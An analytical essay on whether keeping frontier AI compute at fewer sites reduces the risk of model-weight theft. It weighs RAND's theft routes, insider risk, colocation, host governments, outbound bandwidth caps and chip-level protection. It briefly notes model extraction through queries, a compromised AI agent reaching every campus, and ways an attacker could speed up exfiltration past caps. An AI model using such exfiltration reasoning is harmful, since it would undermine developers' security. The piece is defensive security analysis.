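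Consolidating copies of the weights on a few machines also does little to stop theft by people authorized to use those machines. RAND left insiders out of the threats that SL2 covers, but called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

### Which of the 38 routes multiply with sites

RAND lists 38 routes, in nine categories, by which a thief could get model weights. The table separates routes that exist once per developer, however many campuses it has, from those that exist once per campus. This sorting is a judgement that RAND did not make, and a few routes could fit either group.

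| Category | Routes | Multiply with sites | Depend on who staffs or hosts the site | Same for any number of sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Stealing or guessing credentials | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Breaking the access control system | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Going around the security system | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Reaching isolated networks, leaked signals and wiretaps | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
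| Physical access | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 38 | 13 | 4 | 21 |

Almost half of the theft routes that multiply with each added site involve physical access. In one of RAND's examples, robbers overpowered the guard at a Chicago data centre and took servers, the fourth break-in there in two years. The only physical route that does not depend on the number of campuses is access to devices elsewhere, such as a laptop in a hotel room, because that depends on where staff take them.

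Each campus also has its own cooling, power equipment and maintenance firms. The attackers who breached the American retailer Target, exposing the financial data of 110 million customers, got in through a heating and air-conditioning contractor. For this reason RAND wants developers at SL3 to monitor the whole supply chain, including air conditioners. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS that draws on 21 experts, adds the risk of tampering with cables, cooling or power systems before they reach the building. Dividing the same chips among five campuses adds few chip deliveries, since those depend mostly on how many chips the developer buys, but it requires five sets of building equipment, perhaps from five sets of suppliers.

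Computers also leak information through their power use, radio emissions and sound. Many experts told RAND that these signals carry too little data to reveal a whole set of weights, but they can reveal the key that unlocks an encrypted copy. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this kind of eavesdropping, and notes that secret chip designs make it hard for independent researchers to check. A developer has to shield each hall separately.

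The number of links between campuses can grow faster than the number of campuses. If every pair has a direct link, five campuses have 10 links and twenty have 190. If all traffic passes through one hub campus, five campuses have 4 links and twenty have 19. Encryption makes it hard to steal weights from the cable, so the equipment at each end, which handles the keys, is a better target. IAPS also points to management networks, which administrators use to control machines and which are separate from the main network. A thief already inside might send the weights out through one, and each added campus brings another to monitor.

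Isolating a network from the internet is hard. One expert told RAND that unintended communication with the outside happened about 300 times a year on Secret and Top Secret government networks. A developer with isolated networks at five campuses has five places where such communication could occur.

The simplest way an added site increases the risk of theft is by holding extra copies of the weights. Uber kept backups of databases with user data in a less secure environment, and attackers found them. For AI developers, RAND worries about versions saved during training that nobody deleted. If each of five campuses keeps ten old versions, the developer has fifty files to track, and each campus that can read them needs access to decryption keys.

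### Routes that stay the same

Adding campuses does not make a developer more exposed to the theft of a central administrator's login. In 2023, attackers obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key and used it to forge login credentials and get into the accounts of dozens of organisations. Experts also told RAND that some companies give a few people, for instance in legal or operations teams, emergency access to all the encryption keys. Those people need not work at any of the campuses.

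The public interface is the same wherever the chips are. Researchers have recovered a small part of several OpenAI models by sending queries as ordinary customers. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether anyone could recover a whole model this way, with answers ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". A rival can also train its own model on the answers of another company's model, without any contact with a campus.

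These 21 routes stay constant only if the developer runs every campus on the same systems. If it rents from five owners, each with its own logins and software, the routes through credentials and access control multiply too. This conflicts with the earlier advice to give each campus its own accounts and control software so that one mistake cannot stop them all. Separate accounts limit what a thief gets from one stolen password, but if every campus holds the newest weights, any one password may be enough to steal them.

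### How strong the argument is without them

The count suggests that about a third of the routes multiply as sites are added. But a thief will take the easiest route, so the effect on risk depends on each group's share of the risk, not its share of the routes. In the earlier example, a single campus has a 2% yearly risk of theft. If all of that risk comes from routes that multiply, five campuses have a 9.6% yearly risk. If a third of it does, they have a 4.6% risk, and if a tenth does, 2.8%.

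Ordinary thieves probably rely on physical access in only a small share of cases. RAND cites a collection of more than 20,000 American data breaches, of which almost 12% involved some physical element. But those breaches include lost files and stolen laptops, and are weak evidence of how an intelligence service would go after weights. RAND's experts agreed fairly closely about digital attacks but differed widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and hard-to-reach networks. Those four categories contain nearly all the routes that grow with the number of sites or depend on their staff. The argument that concentration reduces theft therefore depends mainly on the risks that experts understand least.

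The share also grows as a developer improves its central security. Suppose a third of the 2% comes from routes that multiply with each added campus, and the developer cuts the rest to a tenth. The risk falls to 0.8% with one campus but only to 3.4% with five, which is more than four times as high. A developer with weak logins and unpatched software would gain more from fixing them than from closing campuses. Once a developer has closed off most remote attacks, keeping the weights at fewer campuses becomes one of the main ways left to reduce the risk.

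### Insiders at one campus and at twenty

Every campus needs technicians, electricians and contractors, and any of them might steal the weights or help someone else do it. Suppose, for illustration, that 150 people at each campus can enter the halls where the model runs, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of attempting a theft that will succeed unless a colleague stops it.

| Campuses | People with access to the halls | Theft if an insider can act alone | Theft if a colleague must be present |
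|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 1.5% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 750 | 7.2% | 0.37% |
| 20 | 3,000 | 26% | 1.5% |

The last column shows the risk under a two-person rule, which bars anyone from working on the equipment without a second authorised person present. I assume that the second person fails to stop one theft in twenty, through carelessness, deception or bribery. The rule cuts the risk about twentyfold, so twenty campuses that enforce it are about as safe as one that doesn't. RAND asks for similar protection in stages. At SL3, more than one person must approve sensitive dealings with the weights, and at SL5 everyone is supervised.

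The table assumes that each new campus adds 150 people. A developer that divides the same chips among more campuses would add fewer, because the need for many technicians depends on the number of chips. If every campus needs 50 of the 150 people regardless of its size, and the other 100 scale with the chips, five campuses would need 750 people and a single campus with the same chips would need 550. Without the two-person rule, the risk of theft would rise by about a third, from 5.4% with one campus to 7.2% with five.

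People who never visit a campus may add more risk than those who work there. In the earlier example, sixty people work directly with the newest model. Suppose each is five times as likely as a technician to steal it successfully, because their access is more useful. Together they add a 3.0% risk however many campuses there are. With the two-person rule for everyone in the halls, the total risk is 3.0% with one campus and 3.3% with five. Cutting the sixty to twenty would lower the five-campus figure to 1.4%, a much bigger reduction than closing four campuses. To reduce this risk without excluding so many researchers, RAND suggests letting them use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult.

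This result depends on the two-person rule working. An intelligence service that recruits one technician may also recruit the other technician. RAND notes that recruiters can hide whom they work for and invent a story that fits the employee's beliefs. A service may also train its own candidates and have them apply for jobs. If the second person stops only half of all thefts, the total risk with sixty researchers is 3.7% at one campus and 6.5% at five, so concentration again reduces the risk considerably.

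AI agents with access to the weights are more like the sixty researchers than the technicians, because a single compromised agent with central credentials could reach every campus. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn of a less dramatic problem, which is that internal AI tools may show employees information they aren't authorized to see.

### Renting space beside other tenants

A developer that wants many sites quickly will often have to rent space in buildings shared with other companies, an arrangement called colocation. Tenants have their own racks but share power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman (2026) report in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres worldwide and roughly a fifth of global computing capacity.

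In a shared data center, an American company could be training its best models inches from the servers of a Chinese tenant that is legally required to cooperate with Beijing's intelligence services. Servers constantly need replacing, often by local contractors on short contracts, and someone with regular access could plant a device or swap a component without hacking anything. Flaws in shared software have also sometimes let one tenant see into another's systems.

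Shah and Feldman describe no case in which a neighbouring tenant stole model weights, and their figures suggest that most shared buildings are small. The risk of such theft is lower at a giant campus with one main user than at the smaller halls that a developer might rent abroad to serve customers. A developer may have little choice of neighbours in those halls. Vacancy has been close to zero for three years, according to Shah and Feldman, and landlords seldom say who else rents space.

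American rules do not fill the gap. A January 2025 rule limited where companies could store model weights and required separate servers for them. A 2024 proposal would have made cloud companies check the identity of anyone training AI on their machines. Shah and Feldman, one of whom worked on national security at the Commerce Department, call both effectively dead. Until a government replaces them, each developer has to ask its landlords about the other tenants and the contractors, separately for every site.

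### Sites under foreign governments

Building a campus in another country exposes the weights to a government that may be able to take them openly, by law or by force. Brookings notes that host governments may have legal powers to make companies hand over data or change how they operate, and that even close allies have their own laws and intelligence priorities. RAND mostly assumed that a foreign state would try to take weights in secret, but it expected developers to have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organisations on their own soil. During Myanmar's 2021 coup, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint.

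The number of governments is what counts here. Five campuses in one country are subject to the same government, which would also have power over a developer with only one campus there. A sixth campus abroad adds a second government, which has power over the land, the electricity and the local staff, and may also have influence over the staff's families.

Encryption helps protect the weights if the developer only stores a copy abroad and keeps the key at home. But a campus that serves customers has to decrypt the weights to run them. Confidential computing could reduce this risk by keeping the data in a processor unreadable to everyone outside it, including the building's owner. RAND's experts strongly favoured it, though in 2024 it was not yet ready for production use.

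Developers may still build abroad. IAPS expects power shortages and slow permits to push many AI data centres outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable. It also says that security costs less to build in from the start than to add later. This gives a new campus an advantage, because the developer can shield the halls, choose the suppliers and separate the networks before the chips arrive. A second site with these features could be safer than the first, but it would still add to the total risk unless the weights were removed from the older campus.

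### One national project or several developers

Some people who want to protect weights propose merging the leading Western developers into a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the work people do. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, examines whether this would make theft harder. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would also have more money than any one developer and probably better access to government security experts.

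The paper gives two reasons to doubt that these advantages would be decisive. A single project might provoke more serious attacks, and provoke them before its defences were ready. It might also have a larger attack surface, because some of that surface grows with the number of people and buildings. Suppose three developers each give sixty people direct access to their best model, 180 in all. If they merge and keep the same staff, there are still 180 possible insiders. If government funding then increases that number to 600, the project has more than three times as many.

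The disagreement is partly about whether to assume that a merger would leave total staff and computing unchanged. If it would, the merger should shrink the attack surface, since engineers would have one set of software to check instead of three. Forethought's objection applies to a merger that makes the effort much bigger, as a merger meant to beat China might.

The earlier formula, which assumes an attacker spends the most profitable amount, can also estimate the effect of more valuable weights. It gave a 30% chance of theft for a developer with 49 units of defence and weights worth 100 to the thief. Three such developers, attacked separately, have a 66% chance of at least one theft. If they merge and pool their defences, the chance is 30% even if the merged project's weights are worth three times as much as one developer's. Those weights would have to be worth more than twelve times as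 much before the merged project was as likely to suffer a theft as the three separate developers. These values are invented, but they suggest that a merger could lower the chance of theft even if it drew much stronger attacks. Each theft would do more harm, though, because the thief would get the West's only leading model instead of one of three.

Forethought finds a merger's effect on theft unclear. It thinks a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to keep trying. It adds that a government could give several developers the same help, or require all of them to meet a high standard. Forethought leans against a merger, mainly because merging would concentrate power.

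Merging developers is a separate decision from closing campuses. One national project could run the newest model at twenty sites, and three competing developers could each keep theirs at one. The three developers would be less exposed to the routes in the table that grow with the number of sites, because they would have three places to guard instead of twenty, while the single project would be less exposed to the routes through logins, software and public interfaces.

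### Why research ideas gain less from fewer sites

A thief can also take the methods behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models.

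Concentrating compute at fewer sites protects model weights partly because the files are so large. Nobody can memorise terabytes or read them out over the phone, as IAPS points out, so a thief has to get access to a machine and move the data. An idea, however, may fit into a few sentences. Experts at a May 2025 workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that even some of the field's most important ideas could leak through an overheard call or a chat at a party.

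The researchers list 44 routes by which ideas can leak, six of which apply only to ideas. These include former employees, conversations designed to draw information out of staff, and people looking over a researcher's shoulder. The experts ranked human intelligence gathering as the greatest concern. Most of these routes go through AI researchers, who would have the same knowledge and work in the same offices and cafés if four out of five campuses closed. Closing campuses would help only where a thief learns a method from the weights, which can reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

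Moving the researchers to one guarded site would do more, because they would work less at home, in shared offices and on the road. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues emphasise compartmentalisation most, which means giving each person only the knowledge their work requires. This can be harder on a single campus where everyone eats lunch together. Two teams in separate cities might keep secrets from each other more easily, but they would also learn less from each other, which might slow research.

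The strictest protection for ideas may involve shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting ideas to hurt productivity more than protecting weights, because the restrictions would affect far more of the daily work. They think a developer could reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only the equivalent of SL2 for its ideas if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

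A thief can run a stolen model at once but needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen training method. A well-equipped rival has all three and can use the method in every model it trains afterwards. A developer could therefore guard one campus perfectly and still lose much of its lead to such a rival if a few researchers go to work for it.

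## Whether the highest level of weight protection requires few sites

Where the thief is a leading state, advocates of the fortress go beyond saying that extra sites add risk. They argue that a developer cannot reach Security Level 5 (SL5), RAND's level for stopping a state's top-priority operations, unless it consolidates. The argument has three steps:

1. SL5 requires certain measures, such as shielded rooms, intensively vetted staff and strict limits on outgoing data.
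2. Those measures are too scarce to equip many sites, or they stop distant sites from working together.
3. A developer that wants SL5 must therefore keep its frontier work at few sites.

The middle step contains two claims, one about scarcity and one about distance, and either could support the conclusion. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that all frontier work requires SL5 and has to run as a single job.

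*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also favours few sites, but for a different reason. It proposes keeping a model's weights at the data centre that trained it and perhaps a few others, so that inspectors can monitor every use of the model. The paper concludes that those sites need extremely strong security, whereas the fortress argument has to show that strong security requires few sites.

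### What the draft SL5 standard requires

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, version 0.1 of March 2026, sets out the measures in the most detail. It comes from a non-profit task force that works with security staff from AI companies and data centre operators. The draft covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and no regulator enforces it. It is meant mainly for a developer that is close to automating AI research and earns more from using its best models internally than from selling them to the public.

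Such a developer starts by building a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system, where staff train, study and use the most valuable models. The network may cover several data centres and offices, including offices in San Francisco, but each must meet all the SL5 requirements.

The developer then places the computers that handle the weights in one or more weight enclaves inside that network. Only code that staff have tested and signed may run there, and nobody may program interactively. AI models that write and run their own research experiments do so outside the enclaves, in confined environments on the wider network. Each enclave must stay inside one facility. A developer may have enclaves at several facilities but may not connect them directly by network.

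A hardware device at the edge of each enclave caps outgoing data at a rate so low that copying the weights would take too long. Staff must move anything larger on encrypted drives. The draft leaves the size of the cap to each developer and lists the right threshold as an open question.

All the network's equipment is in rooms that follow the US government's construction rules for handling its most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed shell, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding stops radio signals from leaking, and power filters prevent anyone from learning about the computing by measuring the electricity supply. In the enclaves, each rack that processes the protected models also needs its own enclosure, which must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Someone must respond to an alarm within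 five minutes if sensitive material is in the open.

Staff have one of five access levels. Only people at the top level may enter the secure rooms unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including the engineers who service the equipment, needs a top-level escort throughout. The developer rescreens top-level staff every 13 months.

Traffic between facilities passes through two encryption devices in series, each from a different manufacturer, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data. Enclave traffic that leaves the secure rooms must also travel in hardened, alarmed conduit, even if encrypted. A developer can lay such conduit between neighbouring buildings but not between sites as far apart as Virginia and Texas.

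These rules restrict the links between sites but don't limit the number of sites, so a developer could comply with one enclave or ten. The draft includes a question about how developers should isolate any power, cooling and fire suppression that their secure sites share, which implies that some developers will have several.

### Whether anyone can secure a long-distance link

The draft leaves open whether long-distance network connections can resist the strongest states, even with several encryption devices in series. The US National Security Agency has said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. A joint statement by the agency and other US officials said the risk was not immediate or widespread. Using devices from two manufacturers protects against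 a mistake in either device, but not against a mathematical advance that breaks a method both use. An attacker could also record encrypted traffic now and read it after such an advance, though by then the model may be out of date.

If long-distance links turn out to be insecure, a developer with one campus is also at risk, because its researchers would probably work in a distant city and connect to the campus over the same kind of link. To avoid this, the developer would have to move the researchers as well as the chips. A developer with several enclaves could avoid the links if staff carried the weights between enclaves and each enclave worked on its own jobs.

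### A cap low enough to stop theft also stops joint training

Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte (8 trillion bits) and the developer wants copying them to take a year. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the cap must be about 254 kilobits per second. A home connection of 100 megabits per second is almost 400 times as fast.

A cap this low still allows a language model to send out roughly 8,000 tokens, or word fragments of about four characters, each second. That is enough for about 260 answers at once if each appears at 30 tokens a second. It would not support a public chatbot, but it might support a research group, especially if little of the model's work has to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before they leave, or sending out only a plan for a less capable model to carry out.

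Training across campuses needs far more bandwidth. If two campuses train one model together, each changes its own copy of the weights, and they must regularly combine the changes. Without compression, one set of changes is as large as the weights. To send 1 terabyte a day, a campus needs about 93 megabits per second, or 365 times the cap.

| Time between full-size updates | Bandwidth needed | Multiple of the cap |
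|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 800 gigabits per second | 3.2 million |
| 1 hour | 2.2 gigabits per second | 8,760 |
| 1 day | 93 megabits per second | 365 |
| 1 week | 13 megabits per second | 52 |

The multiples do not depend on the size of the model. If the weights were ten times as large, the updates would need ten times the bandwidth, but the developer could also raise the cap tenfold and a theft would still take a year. If the developer sets the cap just high enough for the updates to get through, then

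time to copy the weights = time between updates × compression factor

where the compression factor is the size of the weights divided by the size of an update. With uncompressed daily updates, a thief who controls the outgoing link can copy the model in a day. To make the thief wait a year, the developer must either exchange updates once a year or shrink a daily update 365-fold.

Extra enclaves make a cap on outbound data less effective. If five campuses each have an enclave with a copy of the model and a cap of 254 kilobits per second, an attacker who controls all five can take a different fifth of the file from each, which shortens the theft from a year to 73 days. The developer can make the theft take a year again by lowering each cap to about 51 kilobits per second, but then the five enclaves together can send out no more than one could before.

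The theft would take a year if the thief used the whole cap and copied the weights at full precision. A thief who accepts a less precise copy might store each number in a quarter of the space and finish in about three months. Monitoring lengthens the theft, because a thief who tries to hide in ordinary traffic can use only part of the cap. The draft assumes that the weights are much larger than anything that needs to leave the enclave, and says a developer needs other controls if they are not.

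Some developers already limit outgoing bandwidth. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the research institute MIRI, notes that Anthropic uses such limits in ASL-3, its security standard for some of its more capable models. Anthropic has sold the public access to models under that standard, so its limits must either be much looser than the one in the example or apply only to some outgoing routes.

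### Couriers and compressed updates

Two staff members who take 12 hours to carry a 1-terabyte drive from one campus to another move data at about 185 megabits per second, more than 700 times the cap. The draft suggests that campuses could do reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, and exchange their changes once a day on encrypted drives, though it calls the idea speculative.

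The logistics would be demanding but possible. If one of five campuses combined the changes, it would receive four drives and send out four each day, or nearly 3,000 shipments a year. Half of them might carry a complete copy of the updated model, so the developer would depend on the encryption and on never sending the keys along the same route.

It is harder to tell whether the training would still work. Chips in one hall can combine their changes every few seconds. At ten-second intervals, that is 8,640 times a day, compared with once a day by courier. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and combining them may produce a worse model than continuous training would.

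Compression would remove the need for couriers. A 365-fold reduction turns 1 terabyte into 2.7 gigabytes, which is just within what the cap allows in a day but leaves no room for the enclave's other work. If five campuses have each cut their caps to a fifth so that a theft takes at least a year, each needs a 1,825-fold reduction. The compressed updates would also have to pass through the wider SL5 network, since the draft forbids a direct connection between enclaves.

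The company Pluralis offers some evidence that training can work over slow links. It says it trained a model with 7.5 billion weights over the internet on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards around the world. But at two bytes per weight, that model would take up about 15 gigabytes, so the 1-terabyte model in the example is about 67 times as large. Ordinary internet connections also carry hundreds of times more data than the cap allows. And Pluralis let anyone join with their own machine, which no developer seeking SL5 could do.

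Compression creates a security problem. The cap protects the model only if a thief has to move a terabyte, but a thief who already has an old copy could keep it current by stealing just the small updates.

The distance claim therefore holds for a single training run whose chips must exchange results every few seconds. A developer that wants SL5 has to keep such a run inside one enclave, and so at one facility. This does not mean that the developer's other training runs, experiments and internal use must stay at the same facility.

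The restriction doesn't limit training while the largest run fits on one campus. Epoch AI's finding that final training runs account for only a small share of research compute suggests that many would fit. If a developer needed two campuses to power one run, it would have to choose between that run and SL5, unless couriers or compression worked much better than anyone has shown. The effect also depends on whether a "facility" can be a whole campus, in which case an enclave could hold a gigawatt of chips. If it means one building, the rule could restrict training even on a single fortified campus.

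### How scarce SL5 sites are

A shortage of sufficiently secure sites is a constraint today. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report on model weights, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a top-priority state operation. Nevo's proposed building programme would cost tens of billions of dollars, and Nevo thinks a highly secure AI data centre is unlikely without US government help. The AI data centres that companies are now building will not meet this need by themselves, since IAPS judges that they are not on track to resist advanced states.

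Developers are probably still two levels short of SL5. According to Daily Sabah, two unnamed people told the *Financial Times* that frontier developers are at or just below SL3, but Reuters could not verify the report. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 SL3 controls, designed to be introduced in six to 12 months. SL5 takes much longer because the rooms and chips must first be built and the staff vetted.

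The task force behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and within six months of deciding to. They could move that quickly only at sites they had prepared years earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that without a special effort, SL5 will probably come too late for the automation of AI research. There will therefore be very few SL5 sites for the next few years, whatever layout developers prefer.

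But most of these scarce resources limit the total amount of computing that can reach SL5, not the number of sites. One gigawatt of 100-kilowatt racks would need 10,000 shielded enclosures whether it was in one enclave or split evenly among five. The number of special chips needed also grows with the amount of computing.

The number of vetted staff needed grows partly with the number of sites. In the earlier example, five campuses needed about a third more people in the halls than a single campus with the same chips. One vetting office can screen the staff at every site.

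Other requirements repeat at every site. Keeping two vetted people on duty around the clock takes about ten employees per site, not counting those who do other work. Each site also needs its own alarm response team and complete shell of shielded walls. For two or three large sites, these costs are small next to the price of the chips. Fifty small sites could use up most of a developer's vetted staff.

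The government could relieve part of the shortage. The draft describes its own vetting system as the strongest approximation of a government clearance that private companies can manage, but leaves open whether that is good enough for SL5. It also notes that laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely employers can monitor staff. Nevo wants federal agencies to develop screening for AI staff and points to nuclear regulation as a precedent for any changes in the law. These measures would help a developer equally whether it had one site or five, but they would take time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that some of the strictest measures for protecting research ideas, which overlap with these, will need government support and years of preparation.

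The long preparation time is also a reason to have more than one site. If a developer prepares only one SL5 campus and a drone strike or fire disables it, preparing a replacement could take years. Meanwhile, the developer would have to stop using its best model or run it at a site with weaker protection. A second prepared site, even a much smaller one, would avoid that choice.

### RAND's design for running finished models

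The case for several SL5 sites is easiest to make for models that have finished training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings designed from the start to run a trained model and protect it from the strongest states. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the parts most critical to security meet their specifications.

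| | Draft SL5 standard | RAND's secure inference design |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Training, research and internal use | Running finished models |
| Connections | None to the outside; encrypted links between facilities | Limited, with one-way devices |
| Software | Changeable, once staff have tested and signed it | Fixed |
| Status | First draft, with open questions | Published strategy that calls for prototypes |

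RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says proven technologies are enough to build them today, but asks for detailed design work and prototypes first.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides from March by Comer, who works at RAND, and Young (2026), suggests why engineers accept such limits. Comer and Young started from the losses a data centre must prevent, then removed every step and feature the work did not need. They settled on a special-purpose building that can tolerate delays and interruptions, with fixed software, no networking, few people on site and restricted deliveries. They concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited potential.

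A building like this is well suited to being copied at several sites, because it has no network link to another site that an attacker could use and its small staff eases the shortage of vetted people. Extra sites would also make up for the interruptions. If each centre is available 90% of the time and they fail independently, at least one of two is available 99% of the time.

However, five centres built to the same plan share its mistakes, as the Virginia data centres shared their power settings. An attacker who finds a way into one may be able to enter all five and, with outbound caps like the one in the example, steal the weights in 73 days instead of a year. A developer that copies a design should therefore divide one bandwidth allowance among the copies.

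The design does not show that a developer could spread frontier research in the same way. Researchers change their software constantly, so a centre with fixed software would stop much of their work. Nevo similarly proposes starting with small pilot sites that run models but do not do pretraining, the long first stage of training. The pilots could also hold a model found after training to need stronger protection. Full-scale facilities would follow, and Nevo refers to them in the plural.

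### Protecting the weights inside the chip

If the chip could protect the weights, the building around it would matter less, and a developer could safely use many ordinary data centres. Confidential computing is a step in this direction. Weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only after attestation, a cryptographic check of the hardware and software in use. NVIDIA offers a design that lets a model's owner send encrypted weights to a customer's data centre and, the company says, keep exclusive control of them. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, has published a paper with Anthropic on the same approach.

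The protection falls short of SL5 for now. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and the commercial designs are not meant to stop physical attacks. Those attacks matter most at an extra site, where a thief may reach the machines in person. Even a chip that runs only authorised operations can leak, because an attacker may combine harmless operations into a harmful sequence.

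*AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise finds that confidential computing was not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. It proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing on them inside a sealed boundary. The device would have no general-purpose software and would accept only a small set of requests, such as running the model on a given input.

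Such a module would make the risk of theft depend much less on the number of sites, at least for running models. Training is harder to protect this way, because the modules would have to exchange large amounts of data with one another. Chip makers must also include security features before they finalise a design, years before the chips reach a data centre. A developer choosing its sites now cannot rely on a module that is still a proposal.

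### What SL5 demands of a developer's sites

SL5 requires the measures in the first step of the argument, or very similar ones. The distance claim is correct for a single training run, and the scarcity claim is correct for the next few years. Neither supports the full conclusion, because a developer's frontier work includes many jobs that can run separately, and a shortage of secure rooms does not mean they must all be in one place.

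Advocates of the fortress could still argue that SL5 is a question of degree. In the earlier example, a 2% yearly risk of theft at each of five sites made the total risk 9.6%. To hold the total at 2%, a developer would have to reduce each site's risk to about 0.4%. RAND's experts were not sure that anyone could protect even one site against the strongest states.

The strength of this reply depends on how often such states attack. The 9.6% figure applies only if a state attacks all five sites. RAND expects operations at this level to be rare, so the actual risk is probably closer to the 2% chance that a single attempt succeeds, provided every site meets the full standard.

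A developer that wants SL5 should therefore have as many enclaves as it can fully equip, and no more. With the rooms, chips and staff likely to exist by 2029, that probably means one large enclave for training the newest model and one or two smaller ones elsewhere for running it. The rest of the developer's computing could be spread over any number of other sites, as long as the protected weights never go there.

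Consolidating now would not bring a developer to SL5. A company at SL3 that moved all its frontier work to one ordinary campus would have fewer places to guard, but it would still lack the shielded rooms, vetted pairs and chips that SL5 requires. It would also lose the protection that dispersion gives against strikes and grid failures, years before it could reach SL5.

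## Which work and which copies of the weights can be spread

A developer that can equip only a few enclaves still has to decide where to put the rest of its computing. Brookings asks which workloads can go to which countries, and on what conditions. It plans to develop a framework over the nine months from August 2026, so it has no ranking yet. The same approach works for sites within one country, so a developer doesn't have to choose between one heavily defended site and full dispersal.

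### Comparing work by weights, data exchange and distance

Whether a job can move to another site depends mainly on whether it needs the newest weights, how much data it must exchange with other sites while running, and how close to users it must run.

| Work | Newest weights needed on site? | Exchange between sites | Closeness to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large training run | Yes | Every few seconds | Irrelevant |
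| Experiments on small models | No | Results only | Irrelevant |
| Internal research with the newest model | Yes | Questions and answers | Matters little |
| Serving the best released model to the public | Yes, once it is released | New versions only | Matters little for chat |
| Serving older or smaller models | No | New versions only | Matters for a few uses, such as games |

A large training run is the hardest work to divide between sites, though a company can do it if it pays for the links. According to Guo and Tomlinson, Microsoft connects its data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can train one model almost in real time. They warn that such connections expose internal networks to public infrastructure, where an attacker could intercept or alter the traffic. A developer that trains this way also can't use an outbound bandwidth limit low enough to stop theft.

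Experiments on small models can run wherever there are spare chips, as long as the developer protects the code and results, which reveal research ideas. Internal research with the newest model requires its weights at each site, but each site can work alone and send out only text. Brookings counts both this research and training as part of developing frontier models, and considers foreign sites especially risky for both.

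How computing is divided between training and running models is uncertain. Brookings cites a projection by the consulting firm McKinsey that, from 2027, running models will take more energy than training them. It also cites a report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute that found the trend unclear, because higher demand may lead developers to train larger models. If McKinsey is right, data exchange and distance would not prevent most computing from being spread out. The main obstacle would be that serving a model requires its weights.

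### Serving customers puts the weights at many sites

Each group of chips that answers customers holds a working copy of the weights. At 100 kilowatts a rack, a 100-megawatt site can power about 1,000 racks, and if each rack runs the model separately, the site holds about 1,000 copies. These copies share one perimeter and one set of guards, so the risk of theft grows mainly with the number of sites rather than the number of copies.

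Developers serve models from many sites partly because demand outgrows any single site. Some customers must also keep their data in a particular country or region, so the model has to run there. Developers also sell their models through cloud companies, which run the models in the cloud companies' own data centres.

AWS's *Data protection* explains that in every region where Bedrock, Amazon's service for this, operates, Amazon keeps one deployment account for each company that supplies models. When a supplier delivers a model, Amazon copies the supplier's "inference and training software" into those accounts. The passage doesn't mention weights, but a region cannot run a model without them. Suppliers have no access to the accounts, so they cannot see customers' questions there and depend on Amazon to guard whatever the accounts hold.

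A model that customers can use from a region doesn't necessarily run there. AWS's *Regional availability* says that Amazon can process a request entirely in the customer's chosen region, anywhere within a wider area such as the EU, or in any commercial region in the world, depending on the type of routing. Customers can use Nova 2 Lite, an Amazon language model, from 26 regions, but Amazon doesn't offer single-region processing for it in any of them. Amazon does offer single-region processing in 21 regions for Titan Text Embeddings V2, a model that turns text into numbers for searching, so each of those regions must have a copy of the model.

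### What developers publish about where their weights are

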